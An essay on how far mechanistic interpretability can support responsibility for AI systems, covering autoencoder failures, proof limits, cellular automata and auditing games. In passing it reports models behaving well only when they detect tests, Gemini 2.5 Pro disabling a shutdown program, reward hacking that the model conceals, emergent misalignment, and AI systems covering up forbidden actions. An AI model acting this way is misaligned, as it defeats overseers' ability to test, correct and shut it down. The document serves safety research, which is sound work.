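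Parameter decomposition, which Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* lists among the company's new methods, divides a model's weights, instead of its activations, into components that add up exactly to the original weights. A weight of 0.7, for example, might be the sum of 0.5 from one component and 0.2 from another. The components should be simple, and for any given input, removing all but a few of them should leave the model's output unchanged. If the method succeeded, it would produce a complete list of the model's mechanisms. In 2025 its developers tested it mainly on tiny networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and by late 2026 Goodfire's most prominent results concerned neurons.

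OpenAI has tried to make models that are easier to explain. Its researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do a particular task, such as closing quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. In that circuit, a few neurons detect an opening mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention layer copies this information to the place where the text ends. A person can follow the whole circuit, which is the goal of this research.

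Sparse models, however, take far more computing power than ordinary models to reach a given level of ability. OpenAI's researchers reported in late 2025 that they could not yet scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep them readable, while frontier models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. A readable small model also doesn't explain a large one already released. Unless sparse models become competitive, they are most useful for learning what kinds of circuits to look for in ordinary models.

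In April 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared this to a medical scan, which can find a tumor without anyone understanding every cell. The target requires neither complete labels nor derivation, and it is weaker than a guarantee because it covers only most problems. It is also closer to what responsibility needs, since a developer who could find most of a model's dangerous tendencies before release would know a good deal about the model's limits. But interpretability that met this target could still miss the worst problem, so the developer would also need to know which kinds of problems it tends to miss.

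### The case for optimism

In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho of Goodfire compares neural networks with living things. Biologists have learned a great deal about cells and organs even though they can rarely observe everything at once and their measurements are imperfect. Researchers who study a neural network can read every weight and activation exactly. They can also repeat an experiment as often as they like, change one number at a time and restore the original afterward. Ho argues that interpretability researchers should therefore find progress easier than biologists have.

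Ho also thinks that models are more orderly than their size suggests. In Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, Goodfire found activations that reflected a species' place in the tree of life. Language models can do addition by a method based on rotation, much like the network that added modulo 113. The amount of work is also less of an obstacle if AI systems can do it. Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked full-time on interpretability, so agents that run experiments and label parts could greatly increase the effort. Goodfire's 2026 study of neurons already relied on such agents.

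Unlimited access means that no fact about a network is hidden, but researchers still have to know which facts to look for. There are as many possible experiments as there are inputs and combinations of parts, too many to run them all. Automation helps most with labeling, where many small tasks can run in parallel. It is less obvious how automation would turn millions of labels into a derivation or a guarantee. Ho acknowledges that "nobody knows exactly how much model behavior can be explained in the limit".

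### The compression argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, believe that the whole effort rests on a mistaken assumption. Their central objection is that complex systems don't compress into short explanations. A frontier model's weights can take up a terabyte or more, while a person can keep perhaps a few pages in mind. An explanation short enough to understand would omit nearly everything, possibly including details that matter.

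The adding network has more than 200,000 weights, yet a page is enough to explain its algorithm, because all 12,769 answers follow from one rule. Much of what a language model learns cannot be compressed this way. No rule yields the capital of Texas from the capital of Ohio, so a complete account of the capitals a model has learned must list each one. The same is true of irregular verb spellings, the plots of novels and the details of tax law. Compression should therefore work much better for a model's procedures, such as going from a city to its state and then to that state's capital, than for the facts those procedures use.

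An optimist can reply that a long explanation can still be useful. Ho points out that scientists understand other complex systems by describing them at several levels of abstraction, so that nobody has to think about all the details at once. No lawyer has read every statute and judgment in force, but a good lawyer can find the ones relevant to a case. A complete account of a model could likewise be a huge reference work that people consult for particular questions.

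This is a good reply when the details that bear on a question are few and easy to find, as in the Dallas example. But a large model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, and if a decision depends on small contributions from most of them, looking up the relevant ones does not shorten the explanation. How often this happens is an empirical question, and it probably varies by behavior.

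The compression argument most weakens the idea that one person could understand everything a frontier model does. It does less to weaken the idea of a guarantee, because a computer can check a proof too long for anyone to read. But Yip and colleagues warn that layers like the MLP layer leave a lot of room for unexpected behavior unless researchers find simpler descriptions of what those layers do. So a guarantee may also depend on compression, though it would not have to reduce the model to something a person could remember.

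### Two laboratories change course

Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the adding network, now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that the team had given up "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering" to work on problems whose solution would make powerful AI safer. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that July, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda had said that full understanding "hasn't really panned out" and that models were too messy for the robust guarantees some people wanted.

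The team also argued that incomplete understanding was already useful. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior appeared to fall to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They corrected a misleading safety test without having to explain the rest of the model.

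Sometimes researchers didn't need to look inside the model. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown program when told it would be shut down before finishing a set of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

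Another reason was that researchers can easily fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error, then found that better scores were a poor guide to whether the method was useful. It now recommends choosing a task with a clear result, such as uncovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and trying the simplest methods first. This is sensible advice for anyone who needs results soon, but it could steer researchers away from work whose benefits are hard to foresee. One reader objected in the comments that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team agreed that some of the field should continue open-ended research, and wrote that it couldn't rule out more ambitious goals succeeding with enough time and money.

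*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay connected with the work on sparse models, defended the older goal of complete understanding. It argued that researchers were finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is actually happening in a model.

Anthropic, the company most closely associated with the goal of complete understanding, announced its own change a year after DeepMind. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand how models work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" toward research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was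 also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey stresses that other work is urgent. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will need ways to detect misbehavior from a model's activations. The team also has to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

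These reasons do not show that complete understanding is impossible. Someone could accept all of them and still expect it to arrive in twenty years, since researchers can move to more urgent work without concluding that their earlier research was hopeless. DeepMind's reasons count more heavily against the goal because they include disappointing results as well as urgent needs. But a few years of slow progress in a small field is weak evidence about what is possible in principle, and the results on neurons have given researchers new reason for optimism since DeepMind's announcement.

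A complete understanding of a model can still come too late for the people responsible for it. Developers replace their best models within months, and an explanation finished ten years later cannot help anyone decide whether to release one. Complete understanding could inform decisions about frontier models only if researchers could analyze a new model in weeks or developers were willing to wait.

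## Partial explanations and what they leave out

If a complete explanation of a frontier model is years away at best, people who have to answer for such a model today must rely on partial ones. Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on what it omits and on whether what it includes is true.

An account can fall short in four ways. Suppose researchers try to explain why Herbert's hiring system gave April a low score. Their account is *incomplete* if it traces part of the score to gaps in her career and leaves the rest unexplained. It is *unfaithful* if it attributes the score to the gaps when the system used her zip code. It is *not unique* if another account, based on her zip code, fits the evidence equally well. And a correct account may *take too much work to find*, so Herbert never gets one.

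### How much is missing

Researchers can measure how much a sparse autoencoder misses by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and checking how much worse the model's predictions get. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this to OpenAI's GPT-4 with an autoencoder that had 16 million features, replacing the activations at just one point, five-sixths of the way through the model. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

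By an older measure, the same autoencoder looks almost perfect. That measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

score = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L is the model's loss in each condition. If the loss is 2 for the intact model, 2.18 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activations set to zero, the score is 9.82 / 10, or 98.2%, which is what Gao and colleagues' autoencoder got. Setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. But a small rise in loss can be the difference between a leading model and a much weaker one.

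Another common score, variance explained, is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how this score can mislead. In some models, a few huge activations put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction, so an autoencoder that gets this direction right scores well whatever else it misses. One autoencoder scored 99.96% while missing 33% of the variation outside that direction. That remaining variation can be as little as 0.12% of the total, so missing a third of it lowers the score by only 0.04 percentage points.

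Even a high score that isn't inflated in this way can hide changes in behavior. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) examined a small transformer that predicts diagnoses from medical histories. Autoencoders at two of its layers explained more than 99.7% of the variance, but the model's top prediction changed in 1.4% of cases with one reconstruction and 1.9% with the other. The fit can also be looser. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the researchers could say only that every replacement layer explained more than 60% of the variance.

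Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point to evidence that these errors are partly systematic, because researchers can predict much of an autoencoder's error from its input activations. This is more worrying than random errors, which tend to cancel out, and it means the autoencoder is probably missing something with a structure of its own. Adding error terms, as in the Dallas graph, keeps the missing part in the calculation but doesn't explain it. Explanations built from neurons need no reconstruction, but they still omit the neurons that researchers prune or can't describe.

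### When the account is wrong

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoder features were useful for a practical task, detecting that a user intends harm. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open models. Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They trained the probe on 4,046 labeled prompts and tested it on 3,850 prompts of new kinds, including harmful requests that used unfamiliar tricks to get around safety training, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

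The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 999 times in 1,000. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a probe based on a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

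They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction. This lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompts, but by 0.048 on new kinds, about 27 times as much. Someone who tested the reconstruction only on familiar prompts would have thought it preserved nearly everything relevant.

That last result shows that the reconstruction is incomplete, since it dropped information about harmful intent. It is less clear whether the probes also show that the features are unfaithful. In an exchange about the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better probes. Smith and colleagues accept that harmful intent may not be a single concept for the model. In that case, the autoencoder could identify the model's concepts correctly and still be of little use for detecting harmful intent.

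Tests with a known correct answer give clearer evidence. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated artificial data from a fixed set of features and trained 200 autoencoders on it. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. The learned direction closest to a true feature was typically 45 to 60 degrees away from it, and the autoencoders used roughly ten times too many features at once. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found a similar problem in a transformer with a known set of true features. The autoencoder had room for exactly the right features, but the ones it learned matched them poorly. Transcoders did better in every configuration.

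Both settings show that an explanation can give a nearly perfect reconstruction without having found the right parts. The settings are artificial, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in commercial models.

Training an autoencoder to preserve a model's predictions, rather than its activations, can reduce the loss in performance. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that when autoencoders are trained only to preserve predictions, the results vary from one training run to the next and the answers are computed differently than in the original model. An explanation can therefore match a model's behavior more accurately while describing its internal computation less accurately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) likewise found that closely copying each layer and closely copying the whole model's behavior do not always go together.

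An unfaithful account is worse for responsibility than an incomplete one. If Herbert knows that half of April's score is unexplained, he knows to look further. If he has a false explanation that seems complete, he may stop looking and give April a false reason for her rejection.

### Rival accounts

An explanation of a computation has to specify both the algorithm and the parts of the network that carry it out, and rival explanations can disagree about either. Suppose a network detects whether exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check separately whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on. The two methods give the same answer in all four cases, so the network's outputs can't show which one it uses. Looking inside the network may not show this either, because it might contain neurons for both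 methods.

Autoencoders can disagree in this way even when researchers train them on the same model with the same data. Delisle and Tan found that, of the 50 features that mattered most in one training run, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The important features matched less often because each run represented the one dominant direction with a different set of features.

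This disagreement between runs was largely fixable. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterward. Two runs then shared between 73% and 99.5% of their top 50 features, depending on the model, up from between 4% and 39.5%. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from the method rather than from ambiguity in the network.

Other cases are harder to remedy. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) ran the same experiment with 15 autoencoders for one model, using a direction from each to change what the model did. Every direction worked better than a random one, but how well it worked depended on the autoencoder. Reconstruction quality, the usual basis for choosing an autoencoder, didn't predict which would work best.

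A responsible person can sometimes judge a system's output without knowing which of two rival explanations is right. If either April's college or her zip code lowered her score, Herbert has reason to distrust the ranking in both cases, because either one could be a proxy for race. But if the possible causes are her college and the gaps in her career, he can't tell whether following the system would wrong her. He needs an experiment to distinguish them, such as changing the college on her application and leaving everything else the same.

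### The cost of finding an account

Researchers might hope to settle such questions by searching a network more thoroughly. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation this would take. One problem they analyzed is determining whether a network contains a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the same output as the whole network for a particular input. A network of 50 neurons has about a quadrillion subsets that could be the circuit, and every extra neuron doubles that number.

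Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can solve it efficiently for every network. It remains hard for shallow networks, and also when the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest, under any of the five definitions of approximation they considered. Finding a circuit that matches the network on *every* input is harder still, which may help explain why circuits that look faithful in tests sometimes fail on other inputs.

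Some less ambitious tasks are easy, such as finding a circuit that gives the right output for an input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before that change still gives the right output, and it needs the last neuron removed. But it may also contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful, so a researcher who finds it is still far from knowing how the network produced the output.

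These proofs cover the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. The results are compatible with particular successes, like the circuit for Dallas, but suggest that faster computers and cleverer searches won't necessarily produce the best explanation of a large model.

Developers are not to blame for lacking an explanation that nobody could have found. But they may be to blame for releasing the model without one, like the directors who relied on a hiring system they knew nobody could explain.

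### Proofs that assume the worst

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much an explanation leaves out. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copying the number that gets the most attention.

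A computer can check all 16.8 million possible inputs to find out exactly how accurate such a network is. Someone who understands the mechanism can take shortcuts. For example, the researchers proved that they didn't have to check inputs with four different numbers, because the network is certain to get such an input right if it gets certain simpler ones right. More understanding allowed shorter proofs, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less:

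| Basis of the proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Some knowledge of the mechanism | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The fuller account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were equally accurate in all three cases. The guarantee fell because the shorter proofs simplified the network, and a proof has to assume that whatever the simplification leaves out lowers accuracy as much as it could. The gap between 70.2% and 99.9% therefore measures how far the short account is from being enough by itself.

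Gross and colleagues found that small errors were the main obstacle. In the real networks, the errors in different parts mostly did not accumulate. But the researchers had no short explanation of why, so their proofs had to allow for every error making the next one worse. If the worst-case error grew by 10% at each layer of a large model with 50 layers, it would end up 117 times as large as it started, and the proof would guarantee nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might have to settle for showing what the errors typically do.

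### Bridges and rare harms

Engineers are responsible for bridges without knowing the position of every atom in the steel. This seems to show that people can be responsible for something without knowing almost all of its details, provided they understand what matters for safety. Some interpretability researchers take a similar view of their own work. Smith and colleagues think a decent approximation may be enough to investigate a strange failure or detect deception. Marks doubts that exhaustive and highly accurate explanations would be much more useful than vague ones, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should be useful already.

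When Smith and colleagues examined the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found that one of the best detected question marks. Only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected the data before running their main tests. Marks describes a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies and uses gender as a clue. Researchers identified the features related to gender and removed their influence, without needing examples that separated gender from occupation. But deleting gendered words also worked well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simpler methods could match autoencoders at finding misleading patterns in data.

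The comparison with bridges leaves out that engineers know a good deal about what the atoms can do, even though they don't know where the atoms are. Samples of the same steel behave alike under load, the movements of individual atoms average out, and engineers add a margin of safety, so they have good reason to think that the details they ignore won't bring the bridge down.

Engineers are sometimes wrong about what they can leave out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers understood most of what the bridge would do. They had allowed for the pressure of the wind, but not for the way a steady wind could make the deck twist further and further until it broke apart.

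A neural network could fail in the same way, and a high percentage of explained actions makes this easy to miss. Suppose an account correctly explains 99% of a model's actions, and the model does something seriously harmful once in a million actions. In 100 million actions, the account leaves a million unexplained, and all 100 harmful actions could be among them. An account that explained 99.99% of actions would still leave out 10,000, or 100 times the number of harmful ones. An account would have to explain more than 99.9999% of actions before its coverage alone guaranteed that it explained even one harmful action.

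This shows only what could happen. If harmful actions were no harder to explain than others, the 99% account would cover about 99 of the 100. But there are two reasons to expect it to do worse. Researchers usually train and judge their methods by averages, which rare behavior hardly affects. In DeepMind's experiment, the reconstruction also lost far more of the relevant information on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. On the other hand, researchers can look especially hard for the dangers they already have in mind.

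A partial account is enough only if people have good reason to believe that what it leaves out could not change the answer to their question. They don't have to understand what is left out, just as engineers don't have to track atoms.

For a single decision, researchers can sometimes show that the part they cannot explain was too small to have changed the outcome. Suppose April missed the shortlist by five points, and researchers can explain her score to within one point. The unexplained part as a whole did not keep her off the shortlist, though it might have if she had missed by half a point. But researchers must also make sure that the unexplained point is not the net result of larger effects, such as ten points off for her race and nine points back for something else.

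It is much harder to show that the remainder of a whole model never does anything dangerous. A proof would show this, but worst-case proofs already become much weaker for networks that compare four numbers. Testing could help. If a model completes three million actions without causing harm, a statistician can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below one in a million, as long as later actions resemble those in the test. Developers can also make the remainder less dangerous by limiting what the system can do. If an agent can only draft emails, its unexplained mechanisms cannot send them, although a person may still send a harmful draft.

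The third premise, that an account can be complete enough, is therefore true for some questions about particular decisions, but not yet for whether a frontier model will ever do something rare and disastrous, because nobody has shown that the unexplained part of such a model is harmless.

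## Knowing the mechanism and foreseeing the behavior

Suppose researchers overcame these difficulties and could explain every part of a frontier model. The fourth premise of the argument is that such an account would give people the knowledge that responsibility requires. For foresight and limits, this means that people who know how a model works can tell what it is likely to do and where it will fail. A skeptic can argue that often they can't:

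1. What a model does depends on its mechanism and on its input.
2. Nobody can list the inputs in advance. Users can type anything, and an agent also reads web pages, emails and the results of its own earlier actions.
3. To foresee the model's behavior, people therefore have to work out from the mechanism how the model would respond to inputs that nobody has seen.
4. For some systems, there is no faster way to work this out than to run them.
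5. If frontier models are such systems, people who understand the mechanism have to run the model to learn what it does, just like everyone else.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Researchers can often predict when a single neuron will fire, as Tigges and colleagues did, but this doesn't help much because a model's behavior depends on huge numbers of neurons at once. The fourth step is true of some very simple systems, but it is hard to say how much neural networks resemble them.

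### A system whose rules everyone knows

The standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It has no players and takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbors. The whole mechanism is a set of rules applied to every cell at each step. A live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life. All other cells die or stay dead.

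In Conway's Game of Life, three live cells can form a horizontal row. The cells at the ends have one live neighbor each, so they die. The middle cell has two, so it survives. The dead cells directly above and below it have three each, so they come to life. The row has become a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again. The pattern is a row after every even number of steps, so we know without running it that it will be a row after a million.

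Other patterns are much harder to foresee. The R-pentomino starts with only five live cells but takes 1,103 steps to settle, and by then it has sent out six "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. People learned this by following the pattern step by step. Conway guessed that no pattern could keep growing forever, and offered $50 to anyone who proved or disproved this by the end of the year. In November a team at MIT led by Bill Gosper won the prize with a pattern that produces a new glider every 30 steps.

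No method can tell, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will ever produce a particular arrangement of cells. People have built computers inside the Game of Life, so a pattern can carry out any program. If such a method existed, someone could build a pattern that runs a program and produces the arrangement only when the program finishes. The method would then reveal whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do. If one could, someone could write a program that used the method to predict whether the program itself would finish, then did the opposite.

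This doesn't carry over directly to language models. A model's calculation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers and always ends, although an agent that keeps reading its own notes and running programs comes closer to the Game of Life. More importantly, Turing ruled out a method that works for *every* program, while developers need one that works for their own model. The row of three cells is easy to predict even though the Game of Life in general is not. So the example shows that knowing a mechanism completely doesn't guarantee that we can foresee its behavior, but a particular network could still be predictable.

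### Predicting less

Responsibility usually requires people to foresee a kind of behavior, which might be much easier than foreseeing each act. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld) tests a mathematical version of this idea on systems simpler than the Game of Life. Each system is a single row of cells, and each cell has the value 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. A rule gives the next value for each of the eight possible combinations of these three values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

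Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a way to summarize each block of cells as one symbol, and for a second rule that predicts the summaries. The two have to satisfy this equation for every starting row:

C(fᴺᵗ(a)) = gᵗ(C(a))

Here a is the starting row, C replaces each block of N cells with its summary, f applies one step of the original rule, and g applies one step of the new rule. The left side is the result of running the original system for N × t steps and then summarizing. The right side is the result of summarizing the starting row and then running the new rule for only t steps. If the two sides are always equal, people can predict the summary without the details.

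Under rule 146, for example, the cells seem to change at random. But suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and label a block 1 if all its cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. The labels follow a simple rule. A block stays 1 only if the blocks on both sides are also 1, so a stretch of five blocks labeled 1 shrinks to three, then to one, and then disappears. Anyone can foresee this without following the individual cells.

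Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 have no summary or finding one would take more computing power. But a summary isn't always easier to predict than the original system, because its rule can be just as complicated.

The hardest case is rule 110, which can carry out any program and is the only one of the 256 that they knew to have no general shortcut. They did find one simple summary of it, which amounts to this fact: the sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterward. This has the form of a safety guarantee, though they call it trivial, as it may be for a physicist. If 01010 stood for a disaster, someone who had studied the rule could promise that the system would never produce it, even though they could predict little else.

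People can sometimes foresee kinds of behavior in a system whose details are unpredictable, but they can't choose which kinds, and the predictable ones may not be the ones that matter. Conway wrote the rules of the Game of Life and still guessed wrong about a kind of behavior, namely whether any pattern could grow forever.

### What neuroscience finds in a microchip

Researchers who study a trained network have to discover its mechanism before they can reason from it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed that this search can easily produce true facts that explain very little. They applied standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and other early home computers. The chip reads an instruction, such as one to add two numbers, switches on the circuits that carry it out, and moves on to the next. Engineers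 understand the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their findings against how it actually works.

They simulated all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, its tiny switches, while it started up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). First they disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, which one game happened to need while starting up and another did not, so it would be wrong to call any of them the "Donkey Kong transistor".

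Other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. They also checked whether earlier activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another, which neuroscientists often treat as a sign of influence. This correctly suggested that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. They then reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns correctly matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but these matches fell far short of explaining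 how the chip computes.

Interpretability researchers also switch off parts of a network and look for parts that respond to particular things, so they can make the same mistakes. A neuron that a model needs to write poetry isn't necessarily a poetry neuron. But these researchers can run better experiments. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been performing a single operation over and over. With a language model, researchers can write prompts that mostly call for one operation, such as going from a city to its state. They can also replace one concept with another and predict the result, as they did with Texas and California. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding test of whether someone understands a part, which is whether they could replace it with an artificial one that does the same job. The researchers who rebuilt InceptionV1's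 curve detector by hand came close to passing this test.

Even with a complete understanding of the chip, the engineers can foresee only some kinds of behavior. They can't tell from the chip what will happen in Donkey Kong, because that depends on the program in the game cartridge. A child who has played the game a few times can predict it better. But the engineers do know some of the chip's limits. Each register is one byte wide, so it can hold only the whole numbers from 0 to 255. They can therefore foresee that any game that keeps its score in a single byte will go wrong at 256, even if nobody has written that game yet. In this case, they can use their knowledge of the mechanism to predict what happens on inputs nobody has seen, which the skeptic thought was impossible without running the system.

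### Finding a tendency before it shows

An inspector can find a crack in the axle of a train that has never derailed. If interpretability could find similar flaws in a model, it would let people predict behavior the model has never shown, which is the most valuable kind of foresight.

The second part of Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons contains a promising example. Developers who don't want a model to help hackers can use unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model forget what it knows about hacking, and then check that it does worse on a test of that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models after unlearning. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Some seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behavior when a particular trigger is present. Someone who had seen the neurons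 would expect that a determined user might get the knowledge back, even though the test scores alone would suggest it was gone.

Researchers at OpenAI found a different kind of warning sign in GPT-4o. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, a surprising effect known as emergent misalignment. In models misaligned this way, certain features that the researchers associated with a "misaligned persona" were more active. The misbehavior increased when the researchers strengthened the most influential feature and decreased when they weakened it. Developers could watch such features during training and step in early. But the researchers found them by studying models that were already misaligned, so the features are most useful for recognizing a problem that people have seen before.

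### Auditing games

A proper test of foresight requires someone who knows the right answer and investigators who don't. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden tendency and other teams try to discover what it is. In a game Anthropic held in 2025, researchers trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, the systems that grade an AI's answers during training, and to avoid admitting this. Three of the four investigating teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

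The result shows that access matters, but it doesn't establish that interpretability made the difference. The successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, and they may have succeeded by searching the training data for suspicious documents, which is much easier than interpreting a network.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) comes closer to separating knowledge of the mechanism from foresight of the behavior. The tool it describes starts with two copies of the model under investigation. One learns to describe a list of activations in ordinary language, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone, so the description has to preserve a good deal of information. The researchers then gave the tool to AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from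 start to finish. These agents did better than agents with other methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

An investigator can read such descriptions far more easily than a graph with thousands of arrows, but they could be misleading. Training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the descriptions are true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "the user is a nurse" means something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training and revealed facts the model had inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. They also checked the findings in their case studies with independent methods. Anyone who relies on the tool to decide whether a model is safe needs similar checks.

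Methods that take fewer resources can still be better for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did this better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A developer who has plenty of examples of a problem should probably train a classifier. But nobody has labeled examples of a behavior they haven't thought of, so methods that need no labels could be most valuable for finding such behaviors.

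### Planted and natural behaviors

Whether success in these games carries over to real models depends on how much a planted tendency resembles one that arises by itself. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow subject, and found that the training left a bias strong enough for simple tools to identify the subject. Researchers often use narrow training to create models with unusual properties, so the training may make some of these models easier to investigate than models whose tendencies arose by themselves.

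In their audits, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find several kinds of planted behavior, including backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits that a model had picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Having the original makes the search much easier, because the auditor can concentrate on what has changed. A frontier model's worst tendency might develop gradually over months of training on many subjects. Its developers could compare it with earlier versions, but they would find a great many changes, most of them harmless.

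A gap between how often audits detect planted tendencies and how often they detect natural ones could greatly affect how much people can learn from a clean audit. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and the auditors find nothing. If audits detect 90% of such tendencies, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If they detect 90% of planted tendencies but only half of natural ones, it falls to about 11%. The audit report would look the same in both cases, and the developers might be unable to tell which figure was right.

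Studies of natural behavior avoid this problem, but researchers can't calculate how much they have missed, because nobody has a list of everything there is to find. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool on it and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this, a behavior nobody had set out to plant.

### Models that suspect a test

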